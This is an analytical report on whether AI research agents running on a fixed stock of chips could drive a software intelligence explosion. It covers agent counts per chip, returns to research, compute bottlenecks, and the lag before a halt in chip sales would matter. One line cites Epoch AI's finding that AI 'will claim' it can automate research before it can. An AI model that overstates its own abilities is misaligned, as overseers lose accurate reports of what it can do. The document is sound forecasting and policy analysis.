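Memory limits also reduce total output when agents run faster. Dean gives an example with a model of ten trillion parameters (weights) on hypothetical chips with the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s and the memory speed of 200,000. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times faster, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. In the formula, then, raising the speed of each agent lowers the number of tokens that each chip can produce, and a developer that wanted faster researchers to ease the serial bottlenecks would have to give up much of its total output.

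Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, describes the test case as a model with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. One GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, although a Blackwell chip counts for only about 2.5 H100e.

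Li applies the index to the world's AI chips in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all chips sold to date to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the peak computing power and 73 percent of the agent capacity.

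The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. The growth rate should also fall, since the move from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, raises agent capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2.

These growth rates support the view that new chip supply matters more. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, chips sold within the past year provide nearly four-fifths of it, compared with about three-fifths of peak computing power. A developer that stopped receiving new chips would therefore fall further behind in agents than in total H100e, though it would still have far more agents than human researchers.

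### Published estimates

An older way to estimate the number of digital workers is to divide the computing power of a fleet of chips by that of a human brain. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, which is equivalent to only about 100,000 workers if a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain figure is very uncertain, and a model may need more or fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

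Epoch AI preferred to count tokens. It estimated that OpenAI used 480,000 H100e to run models, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Together with a second estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages, this gave about 19 trillion tokens a day. The next step was to work out how many tokens equal a day of human work, and here two methods gave quite different answers:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If each of GPT-5's tokens is worth as much as a human one, 19 trillion tokens a day equal 80 million workers.
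- METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long its software tasks take people. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million per workday. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. If the developer in the worked example used its 102,000 H100e equally well, it would have about 1.5 million digital workers, though that figure is just as uncertain. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

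The second method is better for research agents because an agent that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish its work. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes about four times as fast as a person thinks. But if it needs a million tokens to do an hour of human work, that work takes it almost eight hours. If it needs 100,000, the work takes about 48 minutes. Across that range, the 540,000 agents in the table's middle row would match roughly 68,000 to 680,000 people working at the same time.

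Agents also work 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40. Even under the most pessimistic combination of assumptions, 45,000 agents that each need a million tokens to do an hour of human work would do as much as about 24,000 full-time staff. That is several times the research staff of any frontier developer, but less than the "orders of magnitude" that Eth and Davidson expect. The central estimates easily reach that range.

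Dean's forecast is the best known of these estimates. Its headline prediction is that by the end of 2027 a leading developer will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast's table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of 2027, which is at most about half the total output in the headline prediction.

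Both versions of the forecast assume a developer with 15 million H100e, nearly nine times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They also assume specialized inference chips, with about twice the memory speed of ordinary chips for the same arithmetic, and better software that shrinks the model from ten trillion parameters to two trillion while making it more capable. With 102,000 H100e of ordinary chips, the table's figure would drop to roughly 30,000 copies.

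Dean forecast that the leading developer would average about 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI. The rest of the forecast depends on AI progress that had not happened by late 2026. The headline forecast is weak evidence for the installed-base view because most of the chips it relies on had not yet been installed in 2025.

The same problem affects the largest recent figure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* cites an October 2026 report estimating that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains the method. The estimate starts from forecast shipments for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Supply of this memory limits how many AI chips factories can make. The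 estimate converts the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each can run.

If these agents ran nonstop, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less compute per agent. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58, more than most plausible errors in the number of chips would.

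The estimate covers the world's supply, including chips that serve customers and chips not yet made in October 2026. Li and Bye also warn that data centre construction could delay the hardware. The estimate shows how much more labour new supply could bring, but it is little help in working out what one company could do with the chips it already has.

There could also be a glut of chips. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. In that case, developers would have chips to spare for research agents, in contrast to the shortage of 2026.

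Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is sceptical of this whole approach, because it expects cloud companies to use most of their new computing power to serve customers. It also finds it odd to assume that a developer would fill its training cluster with millions of AI researchers. This is a fair criticism of estimates that assign every chip to research, but it matters less for an estimate that assigns only 6 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic already use half or more of their computing power for research and training.

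### How many agents OpenAI runs

Developers could run far more research agents than they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher on a working day. If the organisation had 3,000 people, about 3,000 agents would be running at a time. The worked example allows for 15 times that number in its worst case and 180 times in its middle case, and OpenAI's fleet has grown since.

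Use of AI agents is rising fast. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers, so the ratio of agent hours to researcher hours at least tripled in under three months. Another year at that pace would bring use close to the middle estimate, although one short period is weak evidence of a trend.

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. The agents cost OpenAI less than that to run, but during a shortage it could sell the same capacity to customers. Developers might therefore run fewer agents than their chips allow, because another agent would be worth less to them than selling the capacity.

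A more important reason is probably that people can't yet hand over most of their work. OpenAI classified what its researchers' agents were writing and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs had also grown a lot. High-level planning was still a minimal part, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

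### From agents to researchers

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has reached this goal by its own measurements, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It reports that its agents succeeded more often in July than in January for most levels of task difficulty. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

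That would be a serious obstacle for a large workforce of agents. Suppose 540,000 agents each finish such a task every two hours, and half of the tasks need one intervention. People would have to step in 135,000 times an hour, or 45 times an hour for each of 3,000 researchers, day and night. Human attention would then limit the number of agents a developer could use long before the supply of chips did.

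OpenAI's success rates are also limited evidence, because an AI classifier produced them and they cover only tasks whose outcome the company could determine. Research with a clear outcome is probably the easiest kind to automate. Epoch AI makes a similar point about METR's tests, which many forecasters use to predict when AI will automate research. Fine-tuning a small model is different from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear measure of success.

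METR (2026) cautions that the size of AI's reported contributions to AI research is hard to judge against human effort, and that people report successes more readily than failures. Researchers could instead look for faster progress in the models, but that evidence appears only once a new model has the improved abilities.

Tests by outsiders are less favourable than OpenAI's own figures. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses this work and applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a process:

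overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work that stays slow + share that gets faster ÷ its speed-up)

If agents did 80 percent of the work 100 times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, research as a whole would go only 4.8 times faster. More agents would hardly help, since even infinitely fast ones would raise the figure only to five. Two case studies suggest that the slow share includes judging what counts as a good result, but they can't establish how large that share is.

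Epoch AI's most recent work supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Owen and Bye's answer for Epoch AI to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's work is mostly research and data analysis, so the result is relevant to AI research, but it doesn't establish how the models would perform inside a frontier developer.

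None of this refutes premise 2, which is about a time when AI no longer needs people for important parts of the research. The premise depends on how many copies of such a later model the installed chips could run. That model might be larger than today's, or think for longer before it acts. If it needed ten times as much compute for the same work, the middle estimate of 68,000 to 680,000 human equivalents would fall to between 6,800 and 68,000. A developer would still have more AI researchers than human ones, but at the lower end only two or three times as many, not counting the extra hours AIs can work at night and on weekends.

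Falling costs could increase the number of AI researchers that the installed chips can run. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, find that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Some of that comes from better chips and thinner profit margins, but better software lets developers run more agents of a given ability on the chips they already have. The first model that can replace a researcher may be too expensive to run in huge numbers, but a much cheaper version could follow within months without new chips.

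## Whether more AI researchers speed up research when chips are fixed

More AI researchers would probably speed up research a good deal even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Based on published estimates, the chance that progress would then keep accelerating is close to even. Much of the uncertainty is about whether that many researchers would have enough chips for their experiments.

### How better software feeds back into research

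Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers then improve the software again. But good ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that can be made only once.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

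| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, slowing case | Months | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both cases have diminishing returns. In the slowing case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, while the workforce only doubles. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers, so it takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, so in practice progress would continue until it approached some physical limit.

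Eth and Davidson express the balance between the two forces as a single number, the returns to software research:

r = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is the total research work done so far. Software counts as doubled when the AI researchers' output rises as much as it would if the chips could run twice as many of them, so r covers making the researchers more capable as well as reducing the compute each one needs. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

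Because each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, r determines how the pace changes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice the work, but twice as many researchers share it, so the pace stays the same. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days when r is 0.7, and 19, 12, 8 and 5 days when r is 3.

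Software progress could undermine a policy of cutting off new chips even if that progress slows over time. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly compare this to a year of improvement in leading AI systems today from software and hardware combined. A developer without new chips could therefore keep up something like today's overall pace for a year, if the first doubling really took only a month.

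### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because the human research effort has also been growing:

r ≈ growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

To estimate the top of this fraction, Eth and Davidson collected measurements of how quickly software has become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis of the cost of running language models found a halving every 3.6 months, but that figure also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models. In other fields, the halving time ranged from 25 days for an AI that played the computer game Dota to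 16 months for image recognition.

Research effort is harder to measure, so Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field instead. The first five rows below are Epoch AI's central estimates, as reported by Eth and Davidson. The others come from Tadepalli, who reports two estimates by Ho and Whitfill and one of his own.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
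| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Counting researchers leaves out changes in their ability. A more serious problem for premise 1 is that the researchers' computing power grew throughout the period. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, the historical r is too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed.

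Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring what the installed-base view depends on, because it starts from the fall in computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That requirement fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 6.75-fold. After pooling this figure with three estimates based on training, he uses 2.5-fold a year and compares it with growth in research staff of nearly 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate (0.92) by the logarithm of the second (0.86) gives 1.07.

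Tadepalli also objects to using r alone, because it implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and adds a second condition: the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Otherwise, the remaining human work would limit the pace of research.

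Tadepalli uses the growing length of the tasks that AI systems complete in METR's tests to estimate how fast that share shrinks. This gives a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and again anything above 1 is enough. The first condition is therefore more likely to fail. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

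Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute, so his result indicates whether AI could supply enough research labour but not whether that labour would have the chips to test its ideas.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates the speed and size of a software-driven takeoff. It begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The results are:

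| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here means combined progress from chips and software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so software alone has to make six years of its usual progress to deliver three years of combined progress.

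They hold the developer's chips constant, which they consider conservative. Other assumptions make a takeoff more likely. They assume that nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe or legal, and that better training continues to improve AI as much as it has in recent years. They also assume that labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 (explained in the next part of this section).

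Three inputs largely determine the result. The first is how much faster software progress becomes when the automated researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden assume a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply about 10 times when asked directly and 28 times when asked about each source of the speed-up separately. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below these estimates partly because less capable AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

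The second input is r, for which they use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start with the 1.4 from computer vision and adjust it step by step:

- Better training also produces more capable models, which doubles r to 2.8.
- Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, raise it to 4.
- The lack of growth in experiment compute lowers it to 3.
- Researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
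- Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2.

The range is wide because small changes to these guesses can move r across the dividing line. The factor of two in the first step is a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 instead would make the final value of r almost exactly 1.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 factors of ten, partly by comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn, and call this a massive uncertainty. The limit matters most for the chance of ten years of progress in one year, because that requires the acceleration to last much longer.

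The 60 percent figure for three years of progress in one year depends mainly on the initial jump in the speed of software progress, and less on r. If progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, six years of progress at the old pace would take nine months. At the median values, further acceleration would be slight at first, with each doubling taking about 97 percent as long as the last, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Progress would later slow down as software approached its limits. The initial jump depends on how well a huge workforce can do research with no more chips than before.

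### Why a shortage of experiments could limit the speed-up

A company with 900 times as much research labour and the same chips would have 1/900 as much experiment compute for each unit of labour. Economists have a formula for how two such inputs combine:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is effective research effort, L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, all measured relative to their starting levels. The weight α sets how much labour counts compared with compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

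With negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. For unlimited labour the formula becomes:

highest possible Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K

If labour and compute have equal weight (α = 0.5) and compute stays at its starting level (K = 1), this gives the ceilings in the last column:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Y with 900 times the labour | Highest possible Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 1 | 30 | no limit |
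| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson and Houlden's assumption corresponds to the first row, although they lower the 30 to about 15 to allow for duplicated work. With ρ at −0.5, software progress could become at most four times as fast unless something else changed. By their accounting, that is two years of total progress in one year, which would fall short of even their more modest outcome.

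According to Tadepalli, economic models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, which would cap the speedup at two to four times. But those values come partly from how factories and offices combine workers with machines. That evidence is a weak guide to AI research, because a researcher who is short of computing power can choose experiments more carefully, whereas a driver without a truck can't deliver anything.

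### What companies' choices suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu try to measure the elasticity directly, from the spending of four AI companies. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by shifting a larger share of their spending to compute. The estimate comes from this equation:

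ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The data cover 27 company-years: OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). By this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a takeoff.

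But leading models grew enormously over the same period, so an experiment close to their size also needed far more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

number of experiments ∝ research compute ÷ compute used to train a leading model

Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

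The data are too weak to show which version is right. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, of one unit of research compute to three of training compute, and they applied it to every company and every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could badly distort the second estimate.

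The ratio of experiment compute to final training compute is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, or nine units for every one of final training. A different ratio would affect the elasticity if it changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

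The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. An elasticity of 0.89 would make labour and compute complements, but it would hardly constrain a takeoff, since the ceiling on the speed-up at equal weights would be above 300 times. An elasticity near zero, as in the second version, would rule out almost any speed-up from labour alone. The answer therefore depends mostly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

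### Smaller experiments, and gains that need scale

Davidson and his co-authors reply that a much larger workforce would learn more from the same chips. Forethought's paper mentions several ways, including running smaller experiments, choosing better ones, and wasting fewer runs on bugs. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by only 40 percent. With some further assumptions, this answer gives an estimated software speed-up of 21 times. The estimate is an extrapolation, though, because the scenario leaves each unit of labour with 1/900 of the compute.

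Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments that produce a model of that quality. In the formula, K would then rise without new chips, and so would the ceiling.

More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips only if they can keep learning from models of the same quality. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, developers also use the more efficient algorithms to make their leading models more capable, and near-frontier experiments must use models nearly as capable as those. The number of experiments per leading model therefore stays the same however efficient the algorithms become.

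Small experiments are still useful when researchers can use them to predict the results of large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. But human researchers already work this way, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the elasticity. The reply is therefore strongest if AI researchers become steadily better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. That may well happen, but the survey answers and company data don't test it.

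Some improvements also appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues draw on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that better algorithms made pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 times at small scale. A small test could therefore miss a method that would save a great deal of compute in a very large run.

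Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

If algorithm quality and training compute both start at 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers raise algorithm quality to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100. If compute then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In such a world, a huge research workforce with a fixed stock of chips would mostly produce methods it couldn't use until new chips arrived, which would strongly support the view that new chip supply matters more.

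The real relationship is surely less extreme. Past progress may have favoured large scale only because developers kept getting more chips. They had little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might focus on such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Davidson and Houlden already allowed for this problem when they lowered r from 3 to 1.7. They based the reduction on image recognition, where progress at a fixed level of performance was only 9/16 as fast as Epoch AI's broader estimate. The gap between Gundlach and colleagues' two rates for language models is larger, with progress at small scale about 44 percent as fast as at large scale in logarithms. Replacing 9/16 with that ratio is crude, but it would lower Davidson and Houlden's median r from 1.2 to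 about 0.9, which means progress would slow slightly instead of accelerating.

Long training runs would also slow the loop, though Eth and Davidson expect that more efficient algorithms could shorten them. In one variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden use part of the software progress to shorten training runs, and the broad result stays the same.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Experiments with AI agents give some early evidence about the effect of adding research labour. METR had agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people also compete to train faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, each 1 percent speed-up by human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips for experiments.

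This suggests that adding copies of the same agent soon stops helping on a narrow problem. But METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run, and a frontier developer has many problems to assign to agents. More capable agents might also find improvements that these missed.

OpenAI evidently considers agents worth the computing power, since it has run them on chips that it could have used for experiments. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cunningham and colleagues think agents probably still made up a low share of research spending.

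Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the whole loop was strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year, and the last term at 6.5, based on how the index has risen with training compute. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

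The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but by the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high, and conclude that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining.

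The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms were improving. Other published rates that they list give quite different results in the same formula:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the rate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
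| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already have been enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, too small in every row. These numbers fit "not yet" better, but that reading is uncertain.

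An acceleration could also start and then run out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of two.

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising as models take on more of the work. If the same fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, the gain per point would have been about twice as large, which is above the 15 percent threshold. The 9 percent also comes from a period when people still directed the research, whereas premise 1 concerns a later stage.

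## How long a halt in new chips takes to matter

If chip designers stopped selling AI chips tomorrow, the computing power in the world's data centres would keep growing for three to six months while buyers installed what they had already bought. After about fifteen months, the world would have roughly half the computing power it would otherwise have had. Premise 3, that a takeoff would be largely over before a change in supply altered the stock of chips much, therefore holds for takeoffs that last a few months, but not for those that last two years or more.

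### From wafer to working chip

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon that is cut into dozens of rectangles called dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic dies, which do the arithmetic.

Once a wafer is finished, testing it and cutting it up takes one to four weeks. TSMC then mounts the logic dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging process called CoWoS. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. The memory comes from three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and has to arrive before packaging starts.

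Epoch AI assumes 10 weeks from the finished wafer to the sale of the chip, with a range of 8 to 14. In its separate analysis of 2025 supply, it uses about 16 weeks, possibly because it starts counting earlier in wafer production.

Server makers then build the chips into servers, and data centre operators install them. The time this takes varies a lot. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia claims that the largest cloud companies got its newest systems, Vera Rubin, running in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

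Less experienced buyers can take longer. The drug company Eli Lilly assembled a cluster of just over 1,000 Blackwell chips in four months, which NVIDIA presents as fast. New designs can also cause delays. In *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, a post on his personal blog, Alderson mentions widespread reports that leaks and overheating in the liquid cooling delayed the GB200.

The servers also need electricity. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis counts data centre power among the constraints of earlier years but argues that the main constraint is now a shortage of chips. Where power runs short, chips pile up in storage, and a halt in sales would take longer to have an effect because operators could keep installing the stored chips as power became available.

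Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its use. That delay can include the time it takes to build the server, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker buys the chips. With that delay, four to eight million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in use. If all sales had stopped on the last day of 2025, the stock of running chips would still have grown by 25 to 67 percent.

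The delay before a halt has any effect depends on where in this chain a government imposes it. Adding up the stages gives roughly these figures:

| What the halt stops | How long new chips keep coming online |
|---|---|
| Switching on new servers | not at all |
| Delivering servers to data centres | 1–3 months |
| Selling finished chips | 3–6 months |
| Starting to package chips | 5–8 months |
| Finishing logic wafers | 5–10 months |

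Stocks of parts and finished chips could lengthen the last two delays. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost. Finished and partly finished products accounted for $8.8 billion each. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips, which implies about $13 billion of AI chips in those two categories. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent $52 billion on components in all of 2025, so this stock was worth about three months of their combined production at that year's average rate. But some of it still needed memory and packaging, so a halt at the factories would have left part of it unfinished.

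Individual stockpiles can also be large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025 while it waited for permission to sell them in China. That is about 700,000 H100e, or two-fifths of OpenAI's fleet at the time.

Nvidia's contracts with its suppliers are a much smaller buffer than their value suggests, because most of the money is for parts that the suppliers haven't made yet. A halt in production would stop those parts too. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia had $95 billion of supply commitments and had secured enough inventory and capacity to last beyond the next several quarters. By late October the commitments had reached $390 billion, mainly because of multi-year deals for memory.

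### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose that the stock of running chips grows by a factor g each year, and that a halt takes d years to reach the data centres. If the stock is 1 when the halt begins, it would have been g^T after T years without the halt. With the halt, it grows to g^d and stays there. Once T is greater than d, the halt has made the stock smaller than it would have been by this share:

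shortfall = 1 − g^d ÷ g^T = 1 − g^−(T − d)

A developer does research throughout a takeoff, however, and not only at its end. The total amount of computing done since the halt began may therefore matter more than the number of chips on the last day. In units of the starting stock running for one year, that total is:

- without the halt: (g^T − 1) ÷ ln g
- with the halt: (g^d − 1) ÷ ln g + (T − d) × g^d

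The table below shows both effects for a six-month delay. The 2.5 is the recent growth rate of worldwide chip sales. The 4 is the recent growth rate of OpenAI's fleet, which grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI.

| Time since the halt began | Fewer chips (g = 2.5) | Less computing in total (g = 2.5) | Fewer chips (g = 4) | Less computing in total (g = 4) |
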